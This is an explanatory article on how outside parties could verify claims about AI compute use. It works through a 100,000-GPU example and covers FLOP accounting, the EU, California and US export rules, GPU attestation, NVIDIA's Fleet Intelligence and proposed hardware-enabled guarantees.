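# Verifying claims about AI compute: what each level of evidence shows, from declarations and attestation to raw computation records

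## What is a claim about AI compute, and what counts as evidence for it?

In AI compute verification, an outside party checks what someone says about the use of AI hardware. "Compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation a job uses. A company might tell a regulator how much compute went into a new model, or one government might tell another that a certain data centre trained no models last month. A visitor could not confirm either claim by walking through the data centre, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

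Interest in verifying claims about AI compute comes mostly from proposals for regulation and treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same. There is also commercial interest, because customers can do little to confirm that they are getting the model the provider claims to serve. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare this to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew far more than buyers.

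The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives the usual reasons for checking hardware rather than models. Researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about it to somebody else. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical and countable. Large AI projects need many chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The tools for checking what the chips did are still not ready to deploy, as David (in Somerville) noted in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026).

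### Chips, operations and a worked example

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. AI developers adopted them because a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions that can run side by side. Each multiplication or addition of numbers that may have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of FLOP measures how much computation a chip has done, and FLOP per second measures how fast it computes.

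A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, working out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating. Inference runs an input through the finished model without changing the weights. A chatbot's output comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training and inference share much of their arithmetic because both begin with a forward pass, in which data goes through the model once.

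Now take a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The operator says that for 30 days it ran only inference, with each GPU producing 2,000 tokens per second. The size and the token rate match a feasibility estimate by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, who had NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs in mind. They point to figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek of about 14,800 tokens per second from a machine with eight GPUs, or 1,850 each. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, which gives two totals:

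- Peak capacity: 100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP
- Output: 100,000 × 2,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10^14 tokens

No real workload reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for other chips and for customer requests. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips deliver, and it causes much of the difficulty in this field. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight the model uses. Suppose, as an illustration, that the operator's model uses 50 billion weights per token. Producing 2,000 tokens per second then requires 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a fifth of the GPU's peak, excluding the computation for processing prompts. Over the month, the site would have used about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate answers.

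That leaves about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP of capacity. Most of it may have been unusable, because chips wait for memory while generating text, or part of it may have been used for a training run, and the token count would be the same in both cases.

### Two parties who distrust each other

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security, calling the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The operator of the example site is a prover, and so is a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a public body or a third party.

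The verifier may be deceived, and the prover may lose secrets to the inspection, since the records that would settle the matter contain model weights, code and customers' conversations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which each party is a state acting together with all its companies, and the prover is trying to cheat while the verifier is trying to steal secrets. Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of bargain. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a lay introduction to Cankaya's proposal, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile.

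Much of the technical work relies on hashes. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). If one character of the file changes, the string is completely different, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. A hash can therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment. The prover keeps the file and gives the verifier its hash. If the verifier later asks for the file and the prover hands over an edited version, the verifier can hash it and see that the two hashes don't match. Until then, the verifier learns nothing about the file's contents from the hash, unless they are so short or predictable that someone could try all the possibilities.

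A commitment, such as a hash, fixes the contents of a file but doesn't show that they are true, because a prover can hash an invented log as easily as a real one. Its value as evidence therefore depends heavily on who computed the hash and what data they used.

### Four kinds of claim

People say at least four different things about compute, and evidence that settles one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

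Some claims concern quantity, for example that a model took 10^25 FLOP to train. Any rule with a compute threshold needs such claims, and the parties have to agree on what they are counting. Developers often save memory by letting chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the case of an operator who honestly declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25, because the declaration leaves out this recalculation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their workloads in GPU-hours, of which the example site has 72 million to account for. This avoids the problem but loses some precision, because an hour counts the same whether the chip ran near its peak or spent most of the time waiting.

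A claim can also be about the type of work, usually whether it is training or inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verifiers could, today or in the near future, check both the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists outward signs of a large training run: the number of chips involved, steady utilisation near the peak, and characteristic patterns of communication between chips. But "inference" can cover different kinds of work. In their sample log, Dean and Larsen separate inference for outside customers from inference inside the company. A developer whose current model writes practice material for the next one is doing inference by any technical definition, but a rule meant to slow down AI development might well treat it as something else. An operator's claim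 to be running "only inference" therefore means little until the rule defines which of these uses count as inference.

A claim can also be about which model ran. This matters to customers, and would matter to the parties to a treaty that allowed only approved models. Cankaya expects totals, such as training FLOP or the share of compute used for inference, to be too coarse to catch covert development or deployment, so he wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. He considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, because the amount of compute, the type of work and the model can all match what was declared. Identifying every forward pass is a very demanding standard, and he asks readers of his draft whether it attempts too much. It probably does for a rule that only caps the compute of a training run. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier with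 a narrower claim to check can skip or simplify part of the work.

The hardest claim to support is that nothing else ran. A single forbidden job would refute it, and a hidden job would not appear among the confirmed ones, however many there are. The standard answer is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the prover has every workload verified, shows that none of them contributed to a forbidden training run, and shows that their FLOP add up to the total capacity of its data centres.

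The accounting never balances exactly, so somebody has to decide how large an unexplained remainder is acceptable. This is partly a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that each government was judging how much uncertainty it could accept, and that neither figure came from a seismologist. For AI, Baker and colleagues focus on "large-scale" use, meaning the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. At a site as large as the example, 2,000 chips working for three months equal 6 per cent of capacity for one month, so an accounting error of a few per cent is already close to the amount the verifier is trying to detect.

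The operator in the example has made two of these claims. He has said what type of work ran and that no other work ran. He has made no claim about the model.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Organisations with large AI clusters would report, in confidence, what hardware they own and what they did with it, including model weights, training code and usage data. The verifier then has four things to check, which the framework labels as subgoals:

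- 1A: Is the declaration accurate? At the example site, did the declared model really produce the recorded answers?
- 1B: Is the declared work compliant? The operator might honestly log a fine-tuning job, a short extra round of training, in the second week. The log is accurate and the site has broken an inference-only rule all the same.
- 2A: Did declared hardware do undeclared work? Some of the 100,000 GPUs might have spent their nights on a job that appears in no log.
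- 2B: Does undeclared hardware exist? There might be a second building that the operator never mentioned.

Claims about amount, type and model all belong under 1A. The claim that nothing else ran belongs under 2A when it concerns one site, and also needs 2B when it concerns a whole company or country. The operator here speaks for a single data centre, so a hidden second building would not make his statement false, though it could make it useless to a verifier who is mainly concerned about training at any location.

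If all four checks succeed, it follows logically that the prover has not used large-scale compute in breach of the rules. But a prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap. If the verifier would catch a falsified log 99 times in 100 but a hidden job only one time in five, a sensible cheat would hide the job and face a 20% risk of being caught, so the quality of the log checks hardly matters. Baker and colleagues conclude that the weakest subgoal roughly sets the strength of the whole regime, except when provers spread small violations over several subgoals.

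### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence that a verifier might gather for such a claim, beginning with what the prover can supply alone.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What the verifier can answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The prover's own logs and statements | The prover | What exactly does the prover claim? |
| Attestation | A statement signed with a key held in the chip | The chip's maker and suppliers, and the secrecy of the key | Which device is this, and what software did it load? |
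| Physical measurement | Power meters and other sensors outside the chips | The sensors and those who install and guard them | Does the level of activity fit the declared work? |
| Hashed traffic record | Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link | The taps, and the guards who make sure that no other link exists | Is the data that the prover produces now the data that crossed the link then? |
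| Replay | A second run of a recorded workload | The computers that do the second run | Does the declared workload give the recorded output? |
| Compliance judgement | Tests on work that a replay has confirmed | The tests, and the environment that runs them | Does the work obey the rule? |

Attestation usually involves a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only for calculation, so they stay protected even if an intruder controls the operating system. A developer could use this environment to prove something about a workload to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), AI chips still need research and development before they can do this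 to the standard governance requires.

The later rows of the table do not make the earlier ones redundant. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyzes how much undeclared work could hide behind a given power reading, assuming that nobody can forge the reading and that the declared computation really ran. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption by itself, but replaying the computation can. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of AI models down to the last bit, given the right information about the original run, without needing identical hardware. However, a verifier can only replay jobs that somebody recorded, and still needs the meters and the capacity sum to look for unrecorded ones.

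Cankaya and colleagues place part of this sequence in a pipeline of four numbered levels. Level 2 is capturing evidence as hashes, which corresponds to the hashed traffic record. Level 3 is replay, and level 4 is judging legal compliance, the same task as subgoal 1B. Their device works at level 2, on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It sends the verifier only hashes, while the prover stores the underlying data. When the verifier challenges a hash, the data behind it go to a separate, secure cluster, which carries out levels 3 and 4 without showing the verifier the plaintext.

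## What can be concluded from a declaration alone?

The main figure in a declaration about training is usually the total FLOP used to train the model. A developer can calculate it from the model or from the hardware, and a verifier who has the inputs to both calculations can compare the results.

### Counting from the model

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, three times as many as generating text. Two of them go on the forward pass. The other four go on the backward pass, which runs from the model's output back to its input. At every layer the chips do one set of multiplications to carry the error back to the layer before, and another to find the adjustment to the layer's own weights. For a model with N weights, or parameters, and D training tokens, the standard estimate is:

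Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's statement that compute is typically proportional to parameters times training examples. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate suits pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, but it needs care in other cases. If a model sends each token through only part of its weights, N counts only that part. In reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the chips first have to generate the attempts. If the developer discards most of them, generating them can take more computation than the training that follows, and a count of the tokens trained on leaves that computation out.

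### Counting from the hardware

Training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, one of the example site's GPUs performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. With all 100,000 GPUs, the site could finish in under two days and would use about 6% of its 72 million GPU-hours for the month.

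The GPU-hours come from the operator's logs, and the chip's peak speed comes from its data sheet, once the parties agree on a number format (chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits). Utilisation is harder to establish because the developer has to measure or assume it, and the compute estimate changes in proportion to it.

| Assumed utilisation | GPU-hours needed for 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | FLOP inferred from a log of 4.4 million GPU-hours |
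|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8 million | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 5.8 million | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 4.4 million | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 3.5 million | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 2.9 million | 9.5 × 10^24 |

At 64% utilization, which would be unusually efficient for a large run, the same log would correspond to more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which EU law imposes extra duties.

### Two honest figures for one run

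Utilisation has two definitions. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the training mathematically requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all the operations the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that hardware utilisation is easier for an outsider to measure, because measuring model utilisation requires knowing how many tokens the model processed.

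The difference between required and performed operations explains the case of the run declared at 10^25 FLOP, in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25 because they recalculated discarded results. Both figures are true. A 50% gap is on the high side, because repeating the whole forward pass once would raise the count only from six FLOP per weight and token to eight, a third more. If the chips ran at 60% of their peak, a developer who counts only the required operations would report 40%.

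Scher and Thiergart point out that a prover could exploit this gap, which makes it a problem for compute accounting across a whole site. A prover could falsely claim to have done the recomputation and use the missing 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a second job. That would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens.

### What developers have to declare

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The example site could do that much training in three days at 40% utilisation. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and record how it made its estimate. It may estimate compute from the model or from the hardware, provided the result is accurate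 to within 30%. With that margin, a provider who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The gap in Scher and Thiergart's case is larger than the margin, so someone still has to decide whether repeated operations count.

The EU count includes more than the training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work that improves a model's capabilities. At the example site, generating the month's answers took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a fifth of that output became training material for a new model, the inference alone would put the new model's count just above 10^25 FLOP, even though the site had done no training.

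The AI Office checks the figure, mostly by asking for information. The European Commission (2025) set out the Office's powers in its July guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require measures such as a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers who stay outside an approved code of practice may receive more requests. The Office can assess a model's capabilities by evaluating it and can get the parameter count (N) from the weights, but it depends on the developer's records for the amount of training data (D).

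California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The example site would need 29 days of uninterrupted training at 40% utilisation to reach it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for the developers concerned:

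- publishing a safety framework
- posting a report before releasing a new model
- sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- reporting critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 does not require developers to file their compute figure. Developers calculate it themselves to find out whether the law applies, and one whose total is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold, has no reason to show it to anybody. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million. If a developer deliberately miscalculated the figure, an employee would probably be the most likely person to reveal it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's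 main provisions.

New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California enacted its law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A cost threshold is useful to a verifier when a developer rents its chips, because the invoices come from another party.

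The US government once proposed something closer to regular compute reporting. Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) describes quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on tightly networked clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. The example site's peak is exactly 10^20. Officials would have sent follow-up questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

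### The export rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since taken a different approach, in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round chip export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

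TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With 16-bit numbers, each GPU in the example has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of them, less than 1% of the example site's GPUs, reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a similar number of Nvidia H100 chips. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the capacity of linked sites is added together, so a large customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two linked buildings.

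TPP measures capacity, so a rented GPU has the same TPP whether it trains a model, answers questions or sits idle, and nobody has to estimate utilisation. Identifying the customer is harder. The exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This puts some pressure on the data centre to disclose, because otherwise it may find that nobody will sell it chips.

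A few parts of the rule depend on what the chips are used for. Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, but not systems that generate text or images. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier using this exemption must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. The claim that chips are used only for recommendations is the same kind of claim as the operator's that they are used only for inference, and BIS would learn of both from a statement by an interested party.

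The rule also creates a monthly report. Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the exporter reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review, the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use them to count deliveries, but not to find out how the chips were used after they arrived.

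The exporter checks the data centre, the data centre checks its customers, and BIS can investigate any of them afterwards. At each step, someone passes on what someone else has told them. Katten advises data centres to get statements from customers about how they use the chips, including whether they train models, and to write audit rights into contracts.

The penalties are heavy enough for companies to take this seriously. Mondaq (2026) put the maximum civil penalty in October at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and most violations can be penalized even if the company didn't intend to break the rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments. The settlement also requires audits and further declarations, in the form of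 annual certifications.

### What the operator's statement is worth

None of these rules would have required the operator in the example to declare what his GPUs did for 30 days. The European and American state laws apply to developers of particular models, and the export rule applies to chips and customers. If a regulator did require such a declaration, the operator would be liable for lying in it, and investigators would have a dated document to compare with later findings. The requirement would matter most where a court could penalize him. Between rival states, a prover who makes a false declaration may face little more than embarrassment.

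A verifier can also test declared figures against each other. If a developer says that the 70-billion-parameter run took 1.5 million GPU-hours on the example's chips, the implied utilisation is 117%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Purchase records also limit what a developer could have trained. Running at peak for 30 days, 20,000 of these GPUs can do 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to train a 10^26 FLOP model. Electricity bills and cloud invoices are useful in the same way, because somebody other than the prover issues them. The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026 that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would give its government some of these figures.

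Checks like these work best against claims that are too large for the hardware, but a prover hiding a training run has reason to understate its computation. The operator's invoices for 100,000 GPUs are consistent with his declaration, and they would be equally consistent if he had secretly trained the 70-billion-parameter model. He could even report the true number of tokens, provided that the GPU time left for inference produced about 2,130 tokens per second per GPU instead of the declared 2,000. An outsider cannot detect that 6% difference from the declaration alone.

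The prover could declare much more. Scher and Thiergart describe registries that contain everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Such a registry gives a verifier something to test later, especially if a manifest ties its entries to hashes that the prover can no longer change. But the prover still writes the registry, and he will leave out any job he wants to hide.

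## What does a signed hardware attestation add?

The operator wrote every entry in his declaration. Remote attestation gives the verifier a statement that the operator cannot write, because the chip signs it with a key he does not have.

Chip makers built hardware attestation for cloud customers. A customer renting a machine from a stranger wants to know that it is genuine and has the expected software on it before sending it any secrets. Attestation lets the customer check remotely that the trusted execution environment (TEE) protecting the data is real. NVIDIA released the first commercial version for GPUs with its Hopper generation.

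### How a GPU attests

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU. It goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each GPU has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to a genuine device.
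2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) before running it. Further checks follow as more firmware loads. The GPU also takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and mixes some of them with its secret to derive a second key for signing reports.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. Without it, the operator could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Friday, after loading different software.
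4. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values, the correct hashes for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

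These measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not the program that the operator runs on it. Evidence about the program comes from the CPU, the general-purpose processor that controls the GPU. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host's system software never has. The CPU hashes the software that this machine loads at launch and signs the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a full check combines this signed hash with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if the full check succeeds. On a machine with an Intel CPU, the signed hash goes to a verification service at Intel and the GPU's report goes to one at NVIDIA, so the verifier has to trust both companies.

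The launch hash covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the program later fetches model weights or more code from a disk, the hash stays the same unless the program also measures those files.

### What a valid report supports

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a verified GPU report contains: the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are enabled, and whether the nonce and measurements match. The list does not include the workload, the data, the running time or the location.

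| Question about a GPU at the example site | What a verifier can conclude from valid GPU and CPU reports |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | Yes, if NVIDIA's keys and certificates are sound |
| Which driver and firmware does it have? | The exact versions |
| Which software did the virtual machine load? | A hash, which is useful only if someone has examined the software behind it |
| Did that software run all month? | Nothing beyond the moment of the report |
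| Which data and model weights did it process? | Nothing, unless the loaded software measures them |
| Did it do any training? | No, if the examined software cannot train and stayed loaded; otherwise nothing |
| What did other GPUs do? | Nothing |

A match with NVIDIA's reference values means that the driver is authentic. The authentic driver runs both training and inference, so the match is very weak evidence for the operator's claim. The operator's own software matters more, but NVIDIA has no reference values for it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. The group, an industry body that writes standards for this technology, suggests having a single audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on and publishing the software alongside a transparency log, a public record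 that nobody can edit undetected. An operator could still deploy a bad version, but the log would prevent him from hiding it.

### Attestation at the example site

Suppose all 100,000 GPUs attest on the first day, and the verifier sees 100,000 different identifiers. This is better evidence than an invoice, because the verifier now knows that the GPUs exist, work and have particular software on them. But the operator's claim covers the following 30 days.

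The verifier could ask for a new report every day, which comes to three million reports over the month. But at 40% utilisation, the site can do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP between checks, more than half of what it takes to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section. An operator who knew the schedule could save the half-trained weights, restart the machines with the declared software in time for the check, and resume training afterwards. Unpredictable checks with a short response deadline would make this much harder.

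The verifier might also place a small monitoring program inside each attested virtual machine and keep a connection to it open. According to Gu and colleagues, the security processor can reset the GPU, deleting all session keys and wiping the GPU's memory before the host can see it. A change of mode would therefore break the link between the monitored machine and its GPU, and the program could report the break. But servers also crash for innocent reasons, and in a cluster this large someone would constantly have to explain interruptions. False alarms would also be a problem with daily reports. If one check in 10,000 failed because of a bug, the verifier would have 300 failures to investigate by the end of the month.

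In the best case for the operator, he serves his model with software that the verifier has audited, that contains no training code and that can't load any other program. Every GPU attests to running this software, and no session breaks for 30 days. If the hardware is trustworthy, the verifier could then conclude that these GPUs did only inference during that time. The software would need a new audit whenever the operator changed it, which for a commercial AI service may be every few days. The verifier still wouldn't know whether some of the model's answers went into a training set.

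An operator who rents out machines cannot see what the tenants run, because the encryption that protects their data also hides their workloads. The operator could sincerely declare "only inference" based on what they told him, and be wrong.

Attestation also gives no evidence about machines that never attest. Suppose 98,000 GPUs return valid reports and the operator says the other 2,000 are broken. The reports can't confirm that, and 2,000 chips running for months would fall within the range that Baker and colleagues consider large-scale. The verifier needs a separate list of the chips that should be there, which would at least identify the 2,000 to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, which is feasible because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need.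 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a registry to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material.

The links between GPUs are another weak spot, and they matter because a large training run needs many chips to exchange data. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined NVIDIA's B300, a GPU from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. A switch connects the B300s within a server. A tenant can verify the CPU, the GPU's confidential mode and the general health of the connections, but cannot yet get attestation evidence for the switch's management software or routing tables. NVIDIA has been closing some other gaps, and its documentation now describes attestation for several of its network cards and its newest switch chip.

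In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne calls the present technologies a patchwork. He wants to extend them to a whole data centre and combine them with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. He says that much of this exists in some form, but that governments cannot require it or refer to it in treaties without precise standards.

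### Fleet Intelligence and G42's framework

The largest current use of attestation for oversight is probably Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for the owners and tenants of its data-centre chips. The owner installs an open-source program on each server. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the service's general availability in May 2026, the program collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, temperature and utilisation, which is a different kind of evidence.

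On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to catch smuggling. Customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example site alone has, and that it would continue its own inspections at customers' premises.

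NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the method for checking location in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The company has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

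The GPU's signed report doesn't include its location, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Tom's Hardware describes software that estimates location partly from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a device that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. That may be enough to tell whether the device is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

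Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper GPUs, the generation on which the example operator's hardware is modelled, but it offers attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Even with newer chips, the operator could show only that he still had the GPUs he bought and that nobody had altered their firmware. This would help an export official looking for diverted chips, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about whether the site had trained a model.

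In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced that it intends to build a more ambitious "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. The framework would verify where the chips are and who controls them, and give the authorities a continuous view of their location and authorised use. G42 also intends to track compute use with cryptographic methods, including "token-level tracking" of AI workloads. It has not said whether "token" here means the words a model produces or a cryptographic credential, and it has published no protocol that an outsider could assess. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the framework could become a voluntary model for large companies. If the tracking did record which workloads used which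 chips, it would come much closer to verifying the operator's claim than Fleet Intelligence does, but so far G42 has only said that it intends to build it.

### Chips that could attest to their workload

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed addition to an AI chip that would let it produce signed statements about the work it did. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components. A guarantee processor monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering.

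In the design they favour for strong guarantees, the guarantee processor sits in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it can check the work without anyone having to trust the chip's inner workings. One way to build this is to replace the network card, which outside companies might manage without NVIDIA's help. The simplest use would be to keep a log for auditors. In more advanced versions, the processor would apply the rules itself and release only the result, so no auditor would need to see the model.

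At the end of the month, each guarantee processor at the example site might sign a statement of how many FLOP its GPU performed and for what type of work. The verifier could add up 100,000 such statements and compare the total with the operator's declaration. Unlike ordinary attestation, this would cover the whole 30 days, but it would still leave out any GPU without a guarantee processor.

The enclosure has to be stronger for a promise about future work than for a claim about past work. To verify past work, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. For a promise about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when someone tampered with it, because otherwise an operator who no longer cared about being caught could break it open and use the chip without restriction. The parties could also change the rules later, but only if enough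 of the stakeholders named in advance approved the update.

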